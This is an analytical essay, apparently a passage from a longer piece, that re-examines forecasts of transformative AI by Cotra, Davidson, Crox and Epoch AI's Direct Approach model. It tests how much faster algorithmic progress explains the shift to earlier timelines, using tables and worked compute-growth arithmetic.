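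The result isn't very sensitive to the percentage. Moving from 1 to 10 per cent changes the requirement by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which growth of 12x a year would cover in less than a year and a half. The distance between easy tasks and hard ones matters more. With Davidson's original settings, AI can't automate anything until training runs reach 10^30 effective FLOP. If models trained with a thousandth of that were already doing useful research, at least one of those settings was wrong, though not necessarily the requirement for full automation.

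Crox kept the distance and moved the end point, but he could instead have kept the end point at 10^36 and stretched the distance to about nine orders of magnitude. That would treat the first few per cent of tasks as having been unusually easy. Davidson gives a reason to take this seriously, which is that machines may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. Stretching the distance would still bring the date forward somewhat, because AI would start helping with research earlier, but probably by much less than making the requirement five thousand times lower.

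The model isn't well suited to testing this, because its code calculates the compute needed for easy tasks from the compute needed for hard ones. If a user makes the hardest tasks a thousand times more demanding and leaves the 20 per cent mark unchanged, the easiest tasks take less compute to automate. The rush of investment then comes about two and a half years sooner, even though the user assumed nothing that would make early automation easier.

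The formula for constant growth gives a rough check on Crox's dates. Starting from 10^27 FLOP in late 2024 and growing 12x a year, effective compute would reach 2 × 10^32 FLOP in late 2029 and 10^36 in early 2033. The simulation reaches the lower requirement about a year earlier than the formula, probably because it has AI speeding up the research. It reaches the higher one later, probably because it limits training's share of compute.

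### From 2026 to 2035

Crox also built three scenarios, which produce the dates he puts in his summary:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research that 2024 models could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1% to 100% of tasks, in orders of magnitude | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth in physical compute | 4x a year or more | slows from 4x to 2.5x | slows from 4x to 1.5x |
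| Algorithmic progress | 3x a year | slows from 3x to 2.25x | 1.5x a year |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–28 | 2035 |

His headline date of 2030 is the mean, which is close to a plain average of the three scenarios. He worked out the scenarios in spreadsheets because the interactive model made fine adjustments difficult. The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation, when he adds a speed-up taken from the model.

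Only the conservative scenario has slow algorithmic progress. Crox included it because critics thought Epoch AI's method overstated the rate. Its rate of 1.5x a year is a halving about every 20 months, close to the 18 months that the 2026 experiment on data and model design later found. But the scenario also has a higher compute requirement and much slower growth in physical compute, so its later date doesn't show the effect of slow algorithmic progress alone.

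Crox found that modest changes to the algorithmic rate had fairly minor effects. Only a return to something like Davidson's 30 per cent a year made a large difference. If that is right, his dates depend less on whether the rate is 2x or 3x a year than on whether Davidson's rate was badly wrong.

### Alexander's claim about one parameter

In a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander used Crox's work to explain why Cotra's forecast now looked too late. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. He wrote that correcting the estimates of both compute growth and algorithmic progress would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have come "very close".

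His growth rates differ from Crox's, mainly in what they say the older forecasts assumed. The figures for physical compute in the two "assumed" columns are implied by the other numbers:

| Yearly growth | Assumed, Alexander | Assumed, Crox | Measured, Alexander | Measured, Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 1.9x | 3.6x | 4x to 5x |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 1.3x | 3.0x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 2.5x | 10.7x | 12x |

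Both sets of measured rates come from Epoch AI, and they nearly agree. The assumed totals differ more, since growth of ten orders of magnitude would take 18 years at 3.6x a year and 25 years at 2.5x. Crox took his total from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander gives one figure for Cotra and Davidson together. Alexander's 3.6x equals the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have copied it from the wrong row. However, a total of 3.6x would fit his view that the two forecasters were nearly right about spending and prices.

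Alexander's account of the re-run is also misleading. He writes that Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. Crox reports that those numbers give late 2034, and that the date reaches 2030 or earlier only with the lower compute requirement, which Alexander doesn't mention.

Alexander's own figures allow a rough check of the claim. He dates Cotra's forecast to 2053, a wait of 33 years. Replacing the 1.3x algorithmic rate with 3.0x raises total growth from 3.6x to 8.3x a year. If growth is constant, this shortens the wait to 20 years, which gives 2040. Correcting physical compute as well gives 2038. By this arithmetic, he is right that the algorithmic rate was the larger error. Whether 2040 counts as "very close" depends on the comparison. It falls within his range for current opinion, the late 2020s to the 2040s, but is ten years later than the date he says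 matches the current mood.

Alexander could get an earlier date by starting from the distance the forecast had to cover, which he puts at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 8.3x a year would cover that by 2033. But growth of 3.6x a year would have covered it by 2042, so these figures don't reproduce the 2053 forecast he is correcting. Either growth in Cotra's model averaged less than 3.6x a year, or the distance was longer than he says.

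Neither calculation includes Cotra's caps on the total gain from algorithms. In the simplified version of her model described earlier, those caps kept a faster rate from moving the median much. Alexander's claim therefore holds only if the caps are also removed, and Cotra judged those separately from the rate.

A forecaster in 2020 could not have looked up the right rate either. Without Cotra's adjustment, Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time is equivalent to 1.68x a year, which moves the date from 2053 to about 2047 in the same constant-growth arithmetic. Alexander accepts this point, and told a reader that even rounding their rate in the other direction would have left the forecast much too late.

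Running Cotra's spreadsheet with a measured language-model rate, with and without her caps, would settle much of this. The known re-runs of her model don't settle it because they also changed other inputs. Kokotajlo got about 2030 by setting every parameter to his own value, and Hadshar used tournament forecasts for spending and hardware as well as for algorithms.

### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, first published in 2023, starts from a measured rate of algorithmic progress. Its median date for transformative AI is 2029, with a 57 per cent chance by 2030, 85 per cent by 2050 and 91 per cent by 2100.

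The model's baseline for algorithmic progress is the rate for image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The model multiplies this by a factor for how well progress on images carries over to transformative AI, which Epoch AI took from a poll of its staff. The factor's median in the published specification is about two-thirds, so the typical rate is nearer 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 14 months. An older baseline of 0.55, also listed there, would give a halving about every ten months after the same adjustment. Both halving times are longer than the eight months that Ho and colleagues later measured for language models, so the model's early median forecast doesn't depend on that measurement.

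Much of the difference from Cotra comes from the other inputs. Spending on the largest training run grows by between 146 and 246 per cent a year until it nears its ceiling. The compute requirement comes from a scaling law rather than from biology, and Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human reasoning. To turn the bound into a central estimate, the model multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the requirement by five-sevenths. A requirement of 10^32, for example, becomes 10^30, which is reached two years earlier if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

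The probability rises by only 28 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, and by six more in the following fifty years, because growth runs into limits. Simulations that haven't reached the requirement by the time spending and algorithmic gains level off close the remaining gap slowly or not at all. The model's tenth and ninetieth percentiles are 2025 and 2084. A faster algorithmic rate would bring forward the date in runs that would reach the requirement anyway, but would have much less effect on those that stop at a limit.

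In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its estimates for algorithmic progress and spending growth in the same update. It didn't publish the separate effect of each change, so this model doesn't isolate the effect of faster algorithmic progress either. The model's developers also say that its output isn't their considered view of when transformative AI will arrive.

### What the dates refer to

These forecasts are easy to line up as if they were successive estimates of one date, but they refer to different events:

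| Forecast | Event | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | 2050, or 2053 in Alexander's account |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | 2040, or 2043 in Alexander's account |
| Crox, 2025 | AI could do every task people did in the 2020 economy | 2030 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Effective compute passes the estimate for AI that writes science like an expert | 2029 |

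Alexander treats the first three as forecasts of AGI, artificial general intelligence. Davidson's event is more demanding than Cotra's in one respect. His *Takeoff speeds report* counts tasks as automated only when AI can do them and there is enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does them. Crox's event also includes physical work, which needs robots. This adds little time in the model, because automated research improves AI so quickly that the remaining tasks are soon automated too.

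The Direct Approach sets an easier target than Cotra does. A model could write papers that experts can't tell from real ones and still be unable to run a laboratory or manage a company for a year. Part of the gap between 2029 and Cotra's 2050 may therefore come from the easier target rather than faster progress.

"Full automation" also refers to what AI could do rather than how widely it would be used. Davidson thought AI would probably take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If developers made it safe, he expected its use to take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent, because of regulation, caution and resistance from the people it would replace.

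## How much of the shift algorithmic progress explains

In a simplified version of Cotra's forecast, correcting the growth rates shortens the timeline by eight to nine years, and algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that. Its share is smaller if algorithms have improved more slowly since 2020 than the eight-month rate implies, and Cotra's limits on total gains could reduce it to zero. Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022 mainly for three other reasons, which concerned what AI would have to do and how much compute that would take.

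### A worked example

Suppose that the largest training run of 2020 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3, and that transformative AI would need 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods. That requirement is a little below the median for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The gap is 10.5 orders of magnitude.

If growth stays constant at the assumed and measured rates from Astral Codex Ten, the gap closes in:

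| Physical compute, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8x (assumed) | 1.3x (assumed) | 3.6x | 18.8 |
| 2.8x (assumed) | 3.0x (measured) | 8.4x | 11.4 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 1.3x (assumed) | 4.7x | 15.7 |
| 3.6x (measured) | 3.0x (measured) | 10.8x | 10.2 |

Correcting both rates shortens the forecast wait by 8.6 years. If the algorithmic correction is applied first, it accounts for 7.4 of those years and the compute correction for the other 1.2. If the compute correction is applied first, it accounts for 3.1 years and the algorithmic correction for 5.5. Each correction has less effect when it is applied second because the first has already shortened the wait.

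The forecast contained both errors at once, so neither order of correcting them is more correct. Averaging the results from the two orders attributes 6.4 years of the shift, or 75 per cent, to algorithms. Comparing the growth rates gives nearly the same share. The algorithmic rate rises from 0.11 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year and the compute rate from 0.45 to 0.56, so algorithms account for 77 per cent of the combined increase.

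The choice of algorithmic rate matters more than the order in which the two rates are corrected. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes in 14.0 years at the 1.57x a year from the 2026 experiment on data and model design, and in 6.8 years at Ho's guess of 10x a year. At 1.57x, correcting both rates saves only 4.8 years, and algorithms account for at most half of that. Alexander's view that algorithmic progress was the main error therefore holds only if the rate is well above 1.57x. The 10x figure is probably too high here, because Ho meant it as an estimate of recent progress, including post-training, and the example applies it to every year since 2020.

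### Spending, caps and the range of requirements

With the assumed rates, the example gives a date of about 2039, more than ten years before Cotra's median. One reason is that she didn't expect spending to keep growing at the same pace. Discussing her 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she said that if transformative AI hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that amount quickly.

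The example also sets no limit on total algorithmic gains. At 3.0x a year, gains reach about 270,000-fold in 11.4 years, but Cotra capped them at 1,000-fold by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor.

The next table shows how these omissions affect the result. Physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, except in the rows where growth slows to 1.5-fold after ten years. The slowdown is an illustration, not Cotra's own projection.

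| Version of the example | Years at 1.3x | Years at 3.0x | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, no cap | 18.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Algorithmic gains capped at 1,000x | 18.8 | 16.8 | about 2 |
| Compute growth slows after ten years | 26.9 | 12.0 | about 15 |
| Both | 27.3 | 27.3 | 0 |

When compute grows slowly, algorithms have to close more of the gap, so correcting their rate of progress saves more time. A cap on total algorithmic gains reduces the time saved, because a faster rate only reaches the cap sooner. With both slow compute growth and a 1,000-fold cap, algorithmic progress reaches the cap before the requirement is met, whichever rate is right. Correcting the rate therefore leaves the date at about 2047, close to Cotra's actual median.

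However, anyone who accepts the faster rate has good reason to raise the cap as well. At 3.0x a year, methods would have improved 1,000-fold by early 2026, reaching in about six years the total gain that Cotra expected over the whole century.

Cotra also used a wide range of compute requirements, so her dates varied widely. According to *Biological Anchors*, her report gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, about two decades before its median. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress moves the later dates most. In the example without caps, a requirement of 10^31 FLOP is met 5.3 years earlier and one of 10^38 FLOP is met 10.2 years earlier. The correction doesn't affect the cases in which no amount of compute would be enough.

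A single compute requirement is a fair substitute for Cotra's full set of anchors when estimating the median. Astral Codex Ten reports that her estimates barely change if a user removes every anchor except the one based on the human brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

### Counting progress from before 2020

The example treats 3.0x a year as the rate at which methods have improved on those of 2020. There is a serious objection to this:

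1. Cotra's requirement is the compute needed with 2020 methods, so only improvements on those methods can reduce it.
2. The eight-month rate is an average for 2012 to 2023, and the record behind it begins with recurrent networks such as LSTMs.
3. Much of the gain over that period came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.
4. The leading language models of 2020, including GPT-3, were already Transformers.

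If all four points are right, part of the measured gain was already included in Cotra's starting point, and the eight-month rate overstates how far her forecast was off.

Only the third point is open to much dispute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, or 72 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated, but even if it were ten times too high, the switch would still account for about 60 per cent of the total.

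The overlap continues after the switch to Transformers because their advantage grows with compute. In the same study, the advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and more than 1,300-fold at 2023 levels, where compute is also split well between model size and data. Most of that increase comes from larger training runs, so a forecaster who starts with a Transformer in 2020 can't count that part as a further improvement in methods.

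Without the switch, the study's total gain of 3,360x falls to about 9.6x. If all of that remaining gain came in the three years after 2020, methods improved 2.1-fold a year. If only the Chinchilla correction came in those years, the rate was about 1.5-fold. Both rates are higher than Cotra's average of 1.33-fold, but well below the 2.8-fold implied by a halving of required compute every eight months.

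The reply to this objection is that the rate also leaves out progress made after 2020. Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes post-training, and counts better data only where it helps a model predict ordinary text. Gundlach and colleagues leave out more. They found published estimates of up to 3x for better data and 1.68x for better tokenizers, but considered them too uncertain to count in their total. Their study also stops before the first reasoning models. They point out that teaching a model to follow instructions can make it more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

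The other measurements give a rough total for the period since 2020. The experiment on data and model design started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and found a combined gain of about 15x in six years. It left out the Chinchilla correction, worth about 3x for a model like GPT-3. Training models to reason may add another 3x, not counting the benefit of longer answers. Multiplying the three gains gives 135x, or about 2.3x a year, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every ten months.

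At that rate, with physical compute corrected too, the gap in the example closes in 11.5 years. Algorithms then save 4.2 years, compared with 5.5 at 3.0x. The total could be too high, because gains measured separately often don't multiply in full. It could be too low, because it leaves out synthetic data and most improvements that work only in large models. The objection is sound, but on these figures it reduces the correction by only about a quarter.

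### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from roughly 15 to 35 per cent, and gave a 60 per cent chance by 2050. She called the numbers volatile. Readers pointed out odd jumps, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2026 but only 15 per cent by 2030.

She gave these reasons for the earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

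| Reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world | The definition, and so the requirement |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | The requirement |
| Training similar to GPT-3's, with a model closer to the size of a brain, might be enough | The requirement |
| More investment, and help from AI, would speed up research | Algorithms, hardware and spending |
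| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | Confidence that the method works at all |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | Confidence in earlier dates generally |
| Chips in 2020 gave nearly ten times as much computation per dollar as she had assumed | The compute budget |

Only the fourth reason directly concerns the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had projected algorithms, hardware and spending as simple trends, without much thought by her own account. She now wanted a model in which progress responds to investment and speeds up as AI takes over some of the research, as in Davidson's. In giving this reason, she did not say that the rate measured in 2020 was wrong. One reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI that newer data pointed to efficiency doubling every year, and asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years.

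Her first reason was that she now thought less capable AI would be enough. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she had defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She had imagined this would take a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce better ones. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI researchers working ten times as fast would need one year.

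A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that this treats human labour as the main bottleneck, when AI research also needs compute for experiments. If so, automating the researchers would speed up research by much less than a factor of ten. The commenter added that the surprising benchmark results had mostly come from applying simple, known techniques with enormous amounts of compute, in which case the results would be weak evidence of better methods.

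The second and third reasons shortened the effective horizon. Cotra had expected transformative models to practise learning whole new skills, such as a difficult video game, with each attempt taking about as long as a person would need. A model that mostly writes code for AI research might not need that ability. She also gave explicit weight to simply scaling up language models. Their horizon is about one second, compared with 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor, so a model of the same size would need about a thirtieth of the compute.

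Changes like these can matter almost as much as the algorithmic rate. Moving from Cotra's medium horizon to her short one lowers the requirement by a factor of 3,000, which brings the date forward by 6.2 years in the worked example with the original growth rates. Correcting the algorithmic rate alone brings it forward by 7.4 years, and the correction for cheaper chips adds another 1.7 years. The horizon is still disputed. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI will need to handle projects of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself, which is longer than the hours in Cotra's medium anchor.

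One advance in methods pushed Cotra's dates later. Her report assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data, but under the Chinchilla scaling law it needs ten times as much. Because she had based the model's size on the human brain, she concluded that training it would take more data, and therefore more compute, than she had thought.

Commenters thought Cotra's conclusion was backwards, because developers could still use the old rule, and a better rule can't increase the compute needed for the same result. They were right about reaching a fixed level of performance. The conclusion follows only if transformative AI needs a particular number of parameters, and the brain is weak evidence that it does.

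The distinction between the requirement and the rate also matters for post-training. Cotra's new language-model anchor already allowed for a stage of trial-and-error training that used far less data than pretraining. A forecaster who lowers the requirement because such training works well, and also includes that gain in the rate of algorithmic progress, counts it twice.

### Later dates and the reasons for them

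Cotra has continued to give earlier dates, but for different events:

| Year of estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI, with the lower bar | Median about 2040 |
| 2025 | AI outperforms the best human experts at every task they can do remotely by computer | Probably the early 2030s |
| 2026 | AI does all AI research and development without human help | 10 per cent by the end of 2026, much likelier within three to five years |

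The 2025 estimate comes from an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI and other global problems. Cotra also described a panel where most speakers agreed that AI able to do everything humans can was more likely than not by 2030. She had not agreed, because her timelines were somewhat longer.

Cotra's 2022 revision came a year and a half before Ho and colleagues published the eight-month estimate, so that measurement can't explain the first ten years of the shift in her forecast. Cotra said her changes came largely from further thought and conversations rather than from events. She also worried about her incentives. A large revision might make people doubt her earlier work, which could lead her to change too little, but most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, which could lead her to change too much.

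One critic suspected that social pressure had also shaped the 2020 date. The critic thought that if Cotra had used a faster algorithmic rate, she would have adjusted some other input to keep the result respectable. Alexander disagreed, partly because Cotra had essentially one study to draw on for that rate. The critic replied that her 2022 changes showed how many other inputs she could have set differently. If the critic is right, a better measurement in 2020 might not have produced an earlier forecast. Nobody can test this now, but the possibility is a reason to keep the model's arithmetic separate from the history of people's opinions.

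Forecasters who share a model can also disagree. In the written dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra and Kokotajlo both reduce the timeline question to how much compute AI needs and when developers will have it, allowing for better algorithms. They still spend the first part of the discussion on their disagreements.

By 2026 Cotra was revising her forecasts mainly because of how AI systems performed. In January she had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model in January managed about five hours. In February a new one reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She had also given a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated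 that year, and had begun to doubt that estimate after other forecasters called it high. The new results made it seem reasonable to her again.

Other accounts of the change in opinion also emphasise visible results. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists seven pieces of evidence, under headings that include AI companies' revenue, METR's graph of task lengths, AI's growing part in its own development and a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI. The falling cost of training is not among the headings.

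But better methods helped produce many of those results. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress accounts for nearly half of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and larger training runs for the rest. So a forecaster who moved to earlier dates because of METR's graph was responding partly to algorithmic progress, even if they didn't change its assumed rate in any forecasting model.
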